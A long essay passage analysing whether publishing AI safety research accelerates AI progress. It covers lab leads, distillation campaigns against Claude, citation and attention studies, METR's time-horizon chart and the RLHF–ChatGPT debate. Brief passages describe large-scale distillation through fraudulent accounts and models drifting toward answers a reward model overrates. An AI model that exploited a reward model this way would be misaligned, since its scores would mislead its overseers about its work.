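Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than double the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms are only one source of capability, so they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Labour is also only one input to finding better algorithms. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's guess is about ten times. Anthropic's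 staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

Cotra's squaring step assumes p = 0. If compute is a harder constraint, p is negative and more labour is required. Making algorithms improve three times as fast on fixed compute takes 9 times the labour at p = 0, about 12 times at p = −0.2, and about 22 times at p = −0.4. So either AI assistance is already worth a great deal of labour, or something else has also changed.

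Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute is another cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute is separate, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With fixed compute, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. If research compute doubles too, it takes only twice the labour. With this correction, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The growth in research compute is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, which is less secure than measuring it. If the inference is right, compute remains a serious limit even at the laboratory where AI does the most to speed up research.

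OpenAI's figures show that automation is also uneven. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as the number of experiments because of bottlenecks elsewhere. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), estimated that the company's agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for serving models to users. The agents also use a lot of compute themselves. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that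 some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day.

Automated research should shorten rediscovery times. If every rival team works twice as fast, the six-month wait in the earlier example falls to three months. For an idea that makes all progress 2% faster, the speed-up then falls from 3.6 days to 1.8. This strengthens the case for publishing, but rediscovery times from before 2025 are probably too long for a paper that appears today.

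The benefit is smaller if we measure it in progress instead of days. When the field moves twice as fast, getting an idea three months early advances rivals as much as getting it six months early used to. Which measure matters more depends on what people would do with the time.

Automating AI research should most shorten the time it takes someone else to find methods that companies already want. For now, it should help much less with ideas whose value only their discoverers have seen, because AI agents do best on tasks that somebody has already specified. OpenAI notes that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

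## Do leaders or followers gain more from a published idea?

Companies at different distances from the frontier gain different amounts from the same safety paper. Suppose the leading company worked out the published method a year ago and kept it secret. The leader then learns nothing from the paper, and very powerful AI arrives on the same day as it would have without publication, but the other companies move closer to the leader.

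Now suppose that nobody had the method before it was published, and that it works only on models so large that just one company can afford to train them. The followers can read the paper, but only the leader can use the method, so publishing it advances the frontier.

A replaceability estimate normally concerns the date on which the first very powerful AI arrives, so it misses any narrowing of the lead. If the leader already had the method in secret, it is literally true that someone else had found it anyway, and the paper could still take months off the lead. A smaller lead also leaves more companies close to very powerful AI at the same time. (Whether a leader would use a longer lead to be careful is a separate question.)

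The leading company has its safety team's method whether or not the team publishes it, so the decision to publish matters almost entirely for its effect on the company's lead over its competitors.

### Three days for one company, two months for another

Suppose the leader already uses something nearly as good as the published method, so the paper makes the leader's research only 2% faster. The leader's own staff would have found the improvement five months later. By the earlier formula, gT / (1 + g), the leader gains 150 × 0.02 / 1.02, or about three days. A follower has nothing similar, so the paper makes the follower's research 20% faster. The follower would have needed a year to find the method itself, so it gains 365 × 0.2 / 1.2, or about 61 days.

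| | Without the paper | With the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches very powerful AI | 1 January 2030 | 29 December 2029 |
| Follower reaches it | 1 August 2030 | 1 June 2030 |
| Lead | 212 days | 154 days |

Publication brings the first arrival forward by only three days, but it shortens the leader's lead over this follower by 58 days, more than a quarter. If two other followers, seven and a half and ten months behind, gain as much as this one, the number of companies within six months of the leader rises from none to two.

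If the leader finds the method after five months and says nothing, the follower still needs its full year to find it, so estimates of rediscovery time have to be specific to each company.

A method that works only at the largest scale could instead help the leader more than the follower. If the leader gains 30 days and the follower none, very powerful AI arrives 30 days earlier and the lead grows to 242 days. Someone who mainly fears a close race might welcome such a paper, but someone who wants more time to prepare would not.

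### Companies with a tenth of the compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI examined whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Such companies can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. These strategies close the gap only if they help the smaller companies more than the leaders. For example, if a new method makes everyone's compute go twice as far, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute still has only a tenth of their effective compute.

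Leaders are probably better placed to invent new methods. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. They also pay better. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with less compute do have more reason to look for efficient methods, and they can gamble on a risky design because they lose less if a training run fails. When a method works better at larger scale, as the transformer does, a paper on it helps the leader most, even though everyone can read it.

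A published paper makes replication easier, but Epoch AI doubts that replication can offset a tenfold disadvantage. A company that understood all of a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works, though they may be testing their own ideas. Economists' estimates of spillovers between firms are modest too. In one that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%.

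The three-month delay doesn't apply to fine-tuning methods, which include many safety methods, so followers may gain more from a safety paper than from a paper on training large models from scratch.

The richest rivals may also be the quickest to copy. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the o1 announcement. DeepSeek took 130 days to release R1. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is hearsay about internal work and the second is the time to a finished product. If it is roughly right, though, news of a breakthrough helps the leading companies catch up with one another long before it helps the poorer ones.

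Leaders also copy followers. Large companies read the academic literature and study open models, and researchers change jobs in both directions. *America First*, a newsletter essay on the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques now central to the design of American models. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

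Some of a follower's gain therefore returns to the leader. If the follower in the example publishes its next idea 61 days early, and that idea makes the leader's research 2% faster, the leader gains another 1.2 days, which adds 40% to the three days it gained from the original paper.

Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it called its evidence limited and didn't rule out a surprise. This is weaker reassurance about publication than it may seem, because the paper in the example takes two months off the lead even though the follower never catches up.

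### Training on a rival's outputs

A follower can acquire a capability without learning the idea behind it. It trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, a practice AI companies loosely call distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. One piece of evidence is that people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of the kind OpenAI makes by distillation, preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

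When models are trained on another model's answers, the smaller ones fall further short of the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Of the models trained on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and said that it significantly shortens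 development.

How much distillation shortens development is hard to establish. Anthropic is accusing its own competitors, and nobody has independently verified its counts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank that takes the threat seriously. SCSP also notes that benchmark scores can't separate a Chinese company's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

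In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those developed in China and those derived from the United States, and ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If much of the followers' progress comes from the leader, slowing the leader would slow them too. By the same reasoning, a paper that at first helps only the leader would eventually help the followers, through the outputs of the leader's next model.

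Distillation also changes which papers matter to followers. If a method makes a model write better code, a follower can get some of the benefit by training on the model's answers, without reading the paper. But those answers contain little evidence of methods that make training cheaper, so a follower may only be able to get these from a paper, a leak or its own research.

Leaders can partly close this route. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The difference between 90% and 99% may matter. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, still more than the 4 billion that was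 enough for R1, but a 99% cut would have left only 1 billion.

If the defences against distillation hold, followers lose a substitute for published research, so each paper becomes more valuable to them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind and listed the crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them.

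### Leaders change places

The example assumed that the leader stays in front, but the order changes often. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be converted into months, since the best models have improved by about 15 points a year since April 2024. This gives the following ranges for the period up to February 2026, measured against the trend of the best models:

| Laboratory | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
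|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead | 5.7 months |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead | 7.2 months |
| xAI | 1.0 month | 11.5 months |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months | 7.1 months |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months | 11.9 months |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months | 10.0 months |
| Mistral | 4.6 months | 17.8 months |
| Meta | 5.0 months | 19.5 months |

Much of the range comes from the timing of releases, as it does for open-weight models. Anthropic's largest and smallest lags both came in February 2025. DeepSeek went from nearly twelve months behind in December 2024 to under two in January 2025. Neither company improved that much in a few weeks, but both had been working on models outsiders couldn't see. A public lag is therefore a poor guide to what a company would learn from a paper on a given day.

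Google made a similar jump in 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, scored 157 on the index. Mantell and Stewart reported that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released publicly in October, scored 166, three points below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. (Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line, which explains part of the difference.)

Which company leads also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A paper on training models to write software might therefore narrow Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and one on mathematical reasoning might narrow OpenAI's.

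Helping a follower can also make very powerful AI arrive sooner if the follower might overtake the leader. Suppose the follower in the example had a 10% chance of getting there first even without the paper. The paper then brings the first arrival forward by 61 days in those cases and by at least three days in the rest. The expected speed-up is at least 0.1 × 61 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.8 days, nearly three times the estimate based only on the leader.

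An estimate of 10% would be low for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic in most months. It may be too high for a Chinese company, since Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

### What secrecy reveals

A university safety team can't look up whether OpenAI already uses the team's method. It can only infer this from what companies choose to hide, such as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. METR disclosed that the redactions covered a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, and that some were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

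Anthropic is well placed to judge what its rivals would be slow to find by themselves. But redacting a paragraph has almost no downside for a company, so Anthropic might do it even if the paragraph would save a rival only a week. Some of the redacted material may also have concerned how the company organises its research, rather than the kind of training method a safety team might publish.

Secrecy on this scale makes it more likely that a leader already has what an outsider is about to publish. If there is a 50% chance that the leader in the example has the complete method, its expected gain falls from three days to one and a half, while the follower still gains 61 days. An outside paper therefore advances the frontier less and narrows the lead more when leaders hide more of their work.

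Safety papers from the leading companies have usually been checked before publication for what they might give away to rivals. A company that protects its lead will tend to release a paper only if it expects rivals to gain little or thinks the benefits are worth the loss. University researchers' papers don't go through this check, and the researchers know less about what each company already has. They also have less compute, so fewer of their methods will matter at the frontier, but when one does, they will find it hard to tell whom it will help.

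## What does attention add beyond the technical content?

Suppose a well-known safety team and an unknown university group publish the same training method in the same week. The idea is fully replaceable, with a rediscovery time of zero. But thirty other teams read the well-known team's paper and start building on it at once, while the university group's paper alone would have taken a year to attract them. If their work makes the whole field 1% faster, the earlier formula gives 365 × 0.01 / 1.01, so attention alone makes very powerful AI arrive about 3.6 days sooner.

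Useful ideas can go unnoticed for years, as diffusion models did between 2015 and 2020. Cottier ranked publicity as the largest factor accelerating the spread of models like GPT-3.

### How attention speeds up research

The *existence proof effect* is the acceleration that comes from learning that something can be done, even without learning how. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that an approach can work at all, and a 30% chance that each attempt will succeed if it can. After three failures, the team should lower its estimate that the approach can work to about 26%, which gives the next attempt only an 8% chance. Many teams would stop there. If another laboratory then announces that it has made the approach work, without saying how, the next attempt has a 30% chance again.

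Attention also draws researchers to a famous paper's topic. This speeds up AI less than the number of new papers on the topic suggests, because the researchers who write them stop working on something else. If the topic they left was more useful for building powerful AI, the famous paper has slowed progress.

A respected author or laboratory can give a topic legitimacy, even without a working result, which makes it safe to work on or fund. For example, a student whose supervisor thinks a subject is eccentric may be able to study it once a leading laboratory has published a description of the problem.

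The last mechanism is recruitment, which adds people to the field instead of moving them within it. In the example with five rival teams, adding a sixth team of newcomers cut the average wait for the next idea from six months to five. Some people drawn into the field by warnings about powerful AI later founded companies that build such AI.

Some of these mechanisms are easier to replace than others. Anyone's convincing demonstration can serve as an existence proof, but only someone with enough standing can give a topic legitimacy, and there may be few such people.

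### What happens when a name is missing

The effect of legitimacy is hard to measure because respected researchers also tend to do better work. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, got around this problem by studying email announcements that left out some authors' names. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose members write technical standards for the internet, announces each new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, its clerks often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al" when they were busy. The proposal itself still listed every name on its front page.

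Simcoe and Waguespack compared authors who had chaired an IETF working group, a position much like a journal editor's, with authors who had not. Their sample was 3,719 unsolicited proposals, of which the IETF eventually published about 7%. When the email announcing a proposal showed a chair's name, the chance of publication was 10 percentage points higher than for other authors. When "et al" hid the names, the gap was 3.4 points. Showing the name therefore accounted for about two thirds of the chairs' advantage, or up to three quarters in the version they later published. The exact share is uncertain because the clerks hid a chair's name in only 127 cases.

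Attention seems to explain why a chair's visible name helped a proposal get published. Proposals came up on more of the IETF's mailing lists when the name was visible, and appearing on one or two more lists, or in one or two more messages, was associated with a much higher chance of publication. Hiding names had no effect on another 1,326 proposals, which came from the working groups themselves and often answered a request. The IETF published 47% of those, so members had good reason to read them whoever wrote them.

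If safety papers are similar, a famous laboratory's name adds little to a paper on a problem that every company is already trying to solve, and most to a paper on a subject that companies would otherwise have ignored. Ideas on neglected subjects also take the longest to rediscover.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, found a weaker effect among life scientists. (The title refers to the "Matthew effect", Merton's term for how eminent scientists tend to get more recognition for the same work.) They studied 424 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major American research funder, had given the great honour of appointment as investigators. They counted citations to papers published before the appointment, because an appointment can't improve a paper already in print. They matched 3,636 of these papers with papers by other prize-winning scientists, published in the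 same journal and year, that had almost the same number of citations before the appointment.

The appointment made little difference overall. The clearest gain was for papers published the year before it, which received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched papers, which averaged 68. The gain was larger for papers on new subjects and in less prestigious journals, where readers had less other evidence of quality. But papers from that year also had the shortest citation records to match on, so some of them may simply have been better than their counterparts.

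Azoulay and colleagues also tried a more common method, comparing papers the investigators wrote after their appointment with papers by similar scientists. The investigators' papers did better, but more than a third of the advantage disappeared when both papers in a pair had to come from the same journal. A simple comparison between a famous AI laboratory's papers and everybody else's would therefore probably exaggerate what the laboratory's name contributes.

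### A day at the top of the list

Luck can also make a paper more visible, whatever its quality. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied arXiv, a website where physicists share new papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Every weekday it sends out a list of the latest papers, roughly in the order they arrived after the previous afternoon's deadline. Some authors submit in the first few minutes after the deadline to get the top position, while others submit later in the day and are listed first only because nobody submitted before them.

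Astrophysics papers that by accident came first on arXiv's daily list, a position they held for a single day, had a median number of citations 44% higher several years later than papers further down. In two branches of particle physics, the figures were 38% and 71%. Papers whose authors aimed for the top did even better, with a median of 20 citations in astrophysics compared with 9 for papers whose authors didn't, so these authors evidently knew which of their papers were good. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) reports that particle physics papers near the end of the list gained almost as much as those near the top, perhaps because the end of a list is also easy to notice.

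These large percentages amount to only three to five extra citations per paper. Haque and Ginsparg also suggest that some papers may be more or less interchangeable, in which case early readers' choices could determine which one everybody cites. If so, coming first affects who gets the credit without making physics advance faster. Similarly, an AI researcher who cites a famous laboratory's paper might have cited one from a less famous laboratory and run the same experiments.

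News coverage also appears to increase citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a study of a strike that stopped a newspaper from reaching its readers, although its staff still prepared stories. The research in those stories didn't get the extra citations that the newspaper's coverage normally brought.

### Promoting papers on Twitter

In a randomised trial, chance decides which papers get attention, so quality can't explain a difference between the papers that get it and those that don't. Several journals and groups of scientists have run such trials on Twitter (now X), with conflicting results. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024) reviews four of them and reports a new one. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility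 of research articles* report two more.

| Papers in the trial | Promotion | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|
| 130 in public health | journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years, not significant |
| 694 in cardiology | Twitter, with a day of free access | 12% more, not significant after a statistical correction |
| 112 in thoracic surgery | tweets from 13 accounts | increase of 3.1 against 0.7 after one year, disputed |
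| 48 on headache | press releases, graphics, news and social media | 11–19% more after two years, significant in two of three databases |
| 550 in ecology and wildlife science | one tweet by a scientist, usually with many followers | 7–12% more after three years, not significant |
| 177 in neurosurgery | one post by the journal | 5.35 against 7.09 after two years, not significant |
| 162 in the #TweetTheJournal study | Twitter | median of 1 in both groups after about a year |

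The thoracic surgeons' result stands out, and *Intention to Tweet* (Davis, 2020) reported that it was itself getting a lot of tweets. Four weeks later, a reanalysis in The Scholarly Kitchen (2020) used new citation data and found no advantage for the tweeted papers in any of four years. Citations accumulate, so a real lead of 2.4 in the first year should still have been visible in the second, though the surgeons stand by their finding.

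Most of these trials are consistent with an effect of about 10%, but also with no effect. In Branch and colleagues' trial, tweeted papers got 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the day after, but the difference soon faded. Branch told Chemistry World that papers that are interesting, new or timely enough probably get cited anyway, which is the replaceability argument applied to attention.

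A tweet is a weak treatment, though. The average tweet in Branch's trial led to only 18 clicks on the paper, so the trial is little evidence of the effect of a chatbot that millions of people try, or of a chart that investors quote to one another. All the studies described here also measure recognition, such as citations or publication, rather than whether a field made faster progress.

### The dispute over METR's chart

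The best-known argument about attention in AI safety concerns a chart that METR published in March 2025. It shows how long a task, measured by the time human experts need for it, AI models can complete with 50% success. This "time horizon" had grown from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour, doubling roughly every seven months. Nobody can learn how to build a better model from the chart, so if it speeds up AI, it does so almost entirely by attracting attention.

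In a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 34), METR's head, Beth Barnes, described the organisation's basic mission as making sure that dangerous AI doesn't take the world by surprise.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, argues that the chart both predicts and causes progress. It quotes partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who cited METR's measurements early in 2026 to argue that no exponential trend was a better bet than AI agents' growing ability to complete long tasks. The Atlantic had used the chart as evidence that AI investment was not a bubble. The essay concludes that the chart probably brought in more venture funding, and that for now it is more useful to AI companies and their investors than to the public.

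The essay also compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Carver Mead, who gave the law its name, said it was about "what you're allowed to believe." On this account, a trend line, like an existence proof, convinces people that something is possible, even though nobody has built it yet.

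The chart may also influence which problems people work on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the tasks lasting between a minute and 16 hours come from a collection with public descriptions. Many of them are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and a company could buy or generate training data for those skills. Such training would partly just make the chart less accurate. But a model that gets better at machine-learning engineering is also more useful for AI research, so training for the chart could still bring very powerful AI closer.

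There is little evidence that the chart changed anyone's behaviour. Sequoia's partners may have cited it to support investments they would have made anyway, since they could also see how fast AI companies' sales were growing. The chart also can't have caused the trend it originally described, because companies had already built the models it covered.

Progress accelerated after the chart appeared. One of the chart's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out. At the old pace they would have grown only 2.4-fold. But OpenAI had introduced reasoning models six months before the chart appeared, and these are a more likely cause than the attention it drew. Money that investors commit because of a chart usually takes longer than nine months to turn into data centres and new models.

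Another reply is that the ideas behind the chart are now common knowledge. When few people took very powerful AI seriously, safety researchers contributed a large share of the discussion about it, so they could change many minds. Now the leading companies openly plan for it, and one more paper or convinced colleague makes less difference.

Critics answer that many researchers have adopted the vocabulary without thinking through what it implies. These researchers may talk about human-level AI because that has become acceptable, but dismiss the idea of AI that improves itself. On this view, people who think independently about what comes next still speed up the field by giving everyone else a plan to follow.

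The common-knowledge reply is more convincing for some mechanisms than for others. A topic that is already respectable gains little from another respected author, just as the working groups' proposals gained nothing from a chair's name. But a surprising new result can still be an existence proof, even on a familiar subject.

### Would the attention have come anyway?

A defender of publication can argue that attention is replaceable too. If METR had not published its chart, some other striking result would soon have persuaded the same investors and researchers. The effect of attention therefore depends on how long something else would have taken to attract it. If a publication draws in enough people to make the field 2% faster, and another would have done so four months later, very powerful AI arrives 2.4 days sooner. If nothing else would have done so for three years, the speed-up is about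 21 days.

The quality of METR's chart can be used to argue either that it was replaceable or that it wasn't. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the chart for using unrealistic tasks and timing them with a small, biased sample of people, and argues that it succeeded because it made a widely accepted story look rigorous. If people were that eager for evidence, they would probably have seized on another chart before long. On the other hand, AI already had plenty of benchmarks, and few had attracted much interest outside the field. METR's decision to measure progress in hours of human work may have made the difference, and it isn't obvious that anyone else was about to make the same choice.

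Demonstrations of what a model can do seem easier to replace than warnings from respected safety researchers. Several companies are usually close to releasing something impressive, and they have more reason to publicise it than to issue a warning.

Attention can also help safety. *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, which introduces an interview with her, says that AI companies already knew about the trend and wanted to exploit it, while policymakers were largely unaware of it. If that is right, governments learned more from the chart than companies did. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* accepts that such evidence seems to inform governments, though its author isn't sure that they draw good conclusions from it. Investors are the harder case because they knew less than the companies and could act faster than governments.

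Recruitment can raise safety's share of AI researchers even when most newcomers work on capabilities, because far fewer people work on safety. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a famous result attracts another 100 people. If 10 of them go into safety, safety grows by 1% and capabilities by 0.9%. If only 5 do, safety grows by 0.5% and capabilities by 0.95%. Safety's share rises when the proportion of newcomers who join it is larger than its existing share, which here is about 9%.

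A safety team that has decided to publish still has some control over how much attention it attracts. GPT-3's demonstrations caused more excitement than its paper, so publishing a method without a public demonstration or press campaign will probably draw in fewer investors and newcomers, while giving specialists the same technical content. The drawback is that policymakers and potential safety researchers are also less likely to hear about it.

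## Did safety research on human feedback bring forward the chatbot boom?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January an estimated 100 million people a month were using it. OpenAI had trained it partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that researchers who worried about dangerous AI had been developing for more than five years. How far their research is responsible for the boom depends on how much worse ChatGPT would have been without RLHF, and on how soon somebody else would have built something as good.

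### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Academics trained machines on human ratings and comparisons well before safety teams did. Around 2009 Knox and Stone built TAMER, a program that learned from a person's feedback in simple settings. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole attempts at a task, and Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short clips, with a computer simulating the human answers. Both groups worked on small problems and chose the relevant features by hand.

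In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the same basic approach work with modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. Between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough to train a program on most of the simulated-robot tasks and Atari games tested, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was partly motivated by safety. They hoped people could use the method to tell AI systems what they really wanted, instead of writing down a simplified goal that a system might satisfy in an unwanted way.

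OpenAI tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, then built up a larger team. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RLHF on a version of GPT-2. With only 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because some judges had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

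A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained contractors more carefully and used larger models. People preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. RLHF also made the summaries longer, which explained about a third of the difference in a larger pair of models. Stiennon and colleagues said long-term safety partly motivated them, because the mistakes of more powerful systems would be harder to spot and more dangerous.

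In March 2022 OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3, producing the InstructGPT models, which followed a wide range of written instructions. ChatGPT came eight months later from a different group under John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had turned to language models after seeing what GPT-3 could do. Christiano and others have disagreed about whether Schulman was motivated mainly by safety or by making useful products.

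### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained InstructGPT in three steps.

The first step was *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of good answers, without a reward signal. About 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

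Next they collected comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to get a lot of data. Ouyang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. If two answers score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

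Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the contractors' actual choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If this were all, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and maximised

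r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability after supervised fine-tuning alone. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. They also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because RLHF on its own made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation.

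None of this needed much compute. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 0.13% as much compute as training GPT-3, and reinforcement learning took 1.6%. A lack of compute would therefore not have kept a rival that could train its own GPT-3 from using RLHF.

### Habryka and Christiano

Early in 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that it had not mattered much to AI companies' income so far, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and companies had cruder ways to fix the most obvious problems. RLHF would become more valuable over time, but the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. (He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an *overhang*, meaning progress that is already possible but unused and may later arrive abruptly.)

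Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. Habryka believed that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and gave it at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Habryka also did not think anyone else had been about to do the same, arguing that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 (it was actually two and a half) and that the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

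Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a considerably better model than GPT-3, and had trained it to talk with ordinary users instead of serving software developers. ChatGPT was also free and easy to try. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so they discovered several years of progress all at once. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good conversations.

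At first the $10 billion seemed unreasonable to Christiano, because if GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and better chips all got credit on the same scale, the total would be far larger than the variation in investment to be explained. Habryka then estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 might be $200–500 billion, counting what companies like Google spent internally. It might vary by half from year to year, and about half of that variation might depend on how well products did. That would be $50–125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8–20%. Christiano had been thinking of a narrower definition of investment, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5% in so large a total.

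They still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up AI. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring very powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. This roughly matches the earlier formula. If progress were exactly proportional to investment, a year of 2–5% faster progress would gain 7 to 17 days, and diminishing returns would reduce that. Allowing for everything else, Christiano estimated that the launch of ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

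Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Much of the difference came from Habryka's view that the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at very powerful AI than most AI investment, and so did three to five times as much to speed it up. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much more intense, and was even more worried about the number of companies joining the race than about the lost weeks.

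Christiano also gave a much smaller figure for his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models. His "wild guess" was that it had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. The estimate covers only his contribution, not the rest of the RLHF teams' work or OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, so it isn't comparable to Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks.

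### How long would the boom have waited?

Neither of them calculated the speed-up from when the boom would otherwise have started, though this would show most clearly where they differ. Christiano expected that people would have realised how good language models were by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, which was on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's launch. If the boom made all AI progress 10% faster and would otherwise have begun 104 days later, the speed-up is 104 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about nine days, which is within Christiano's range.

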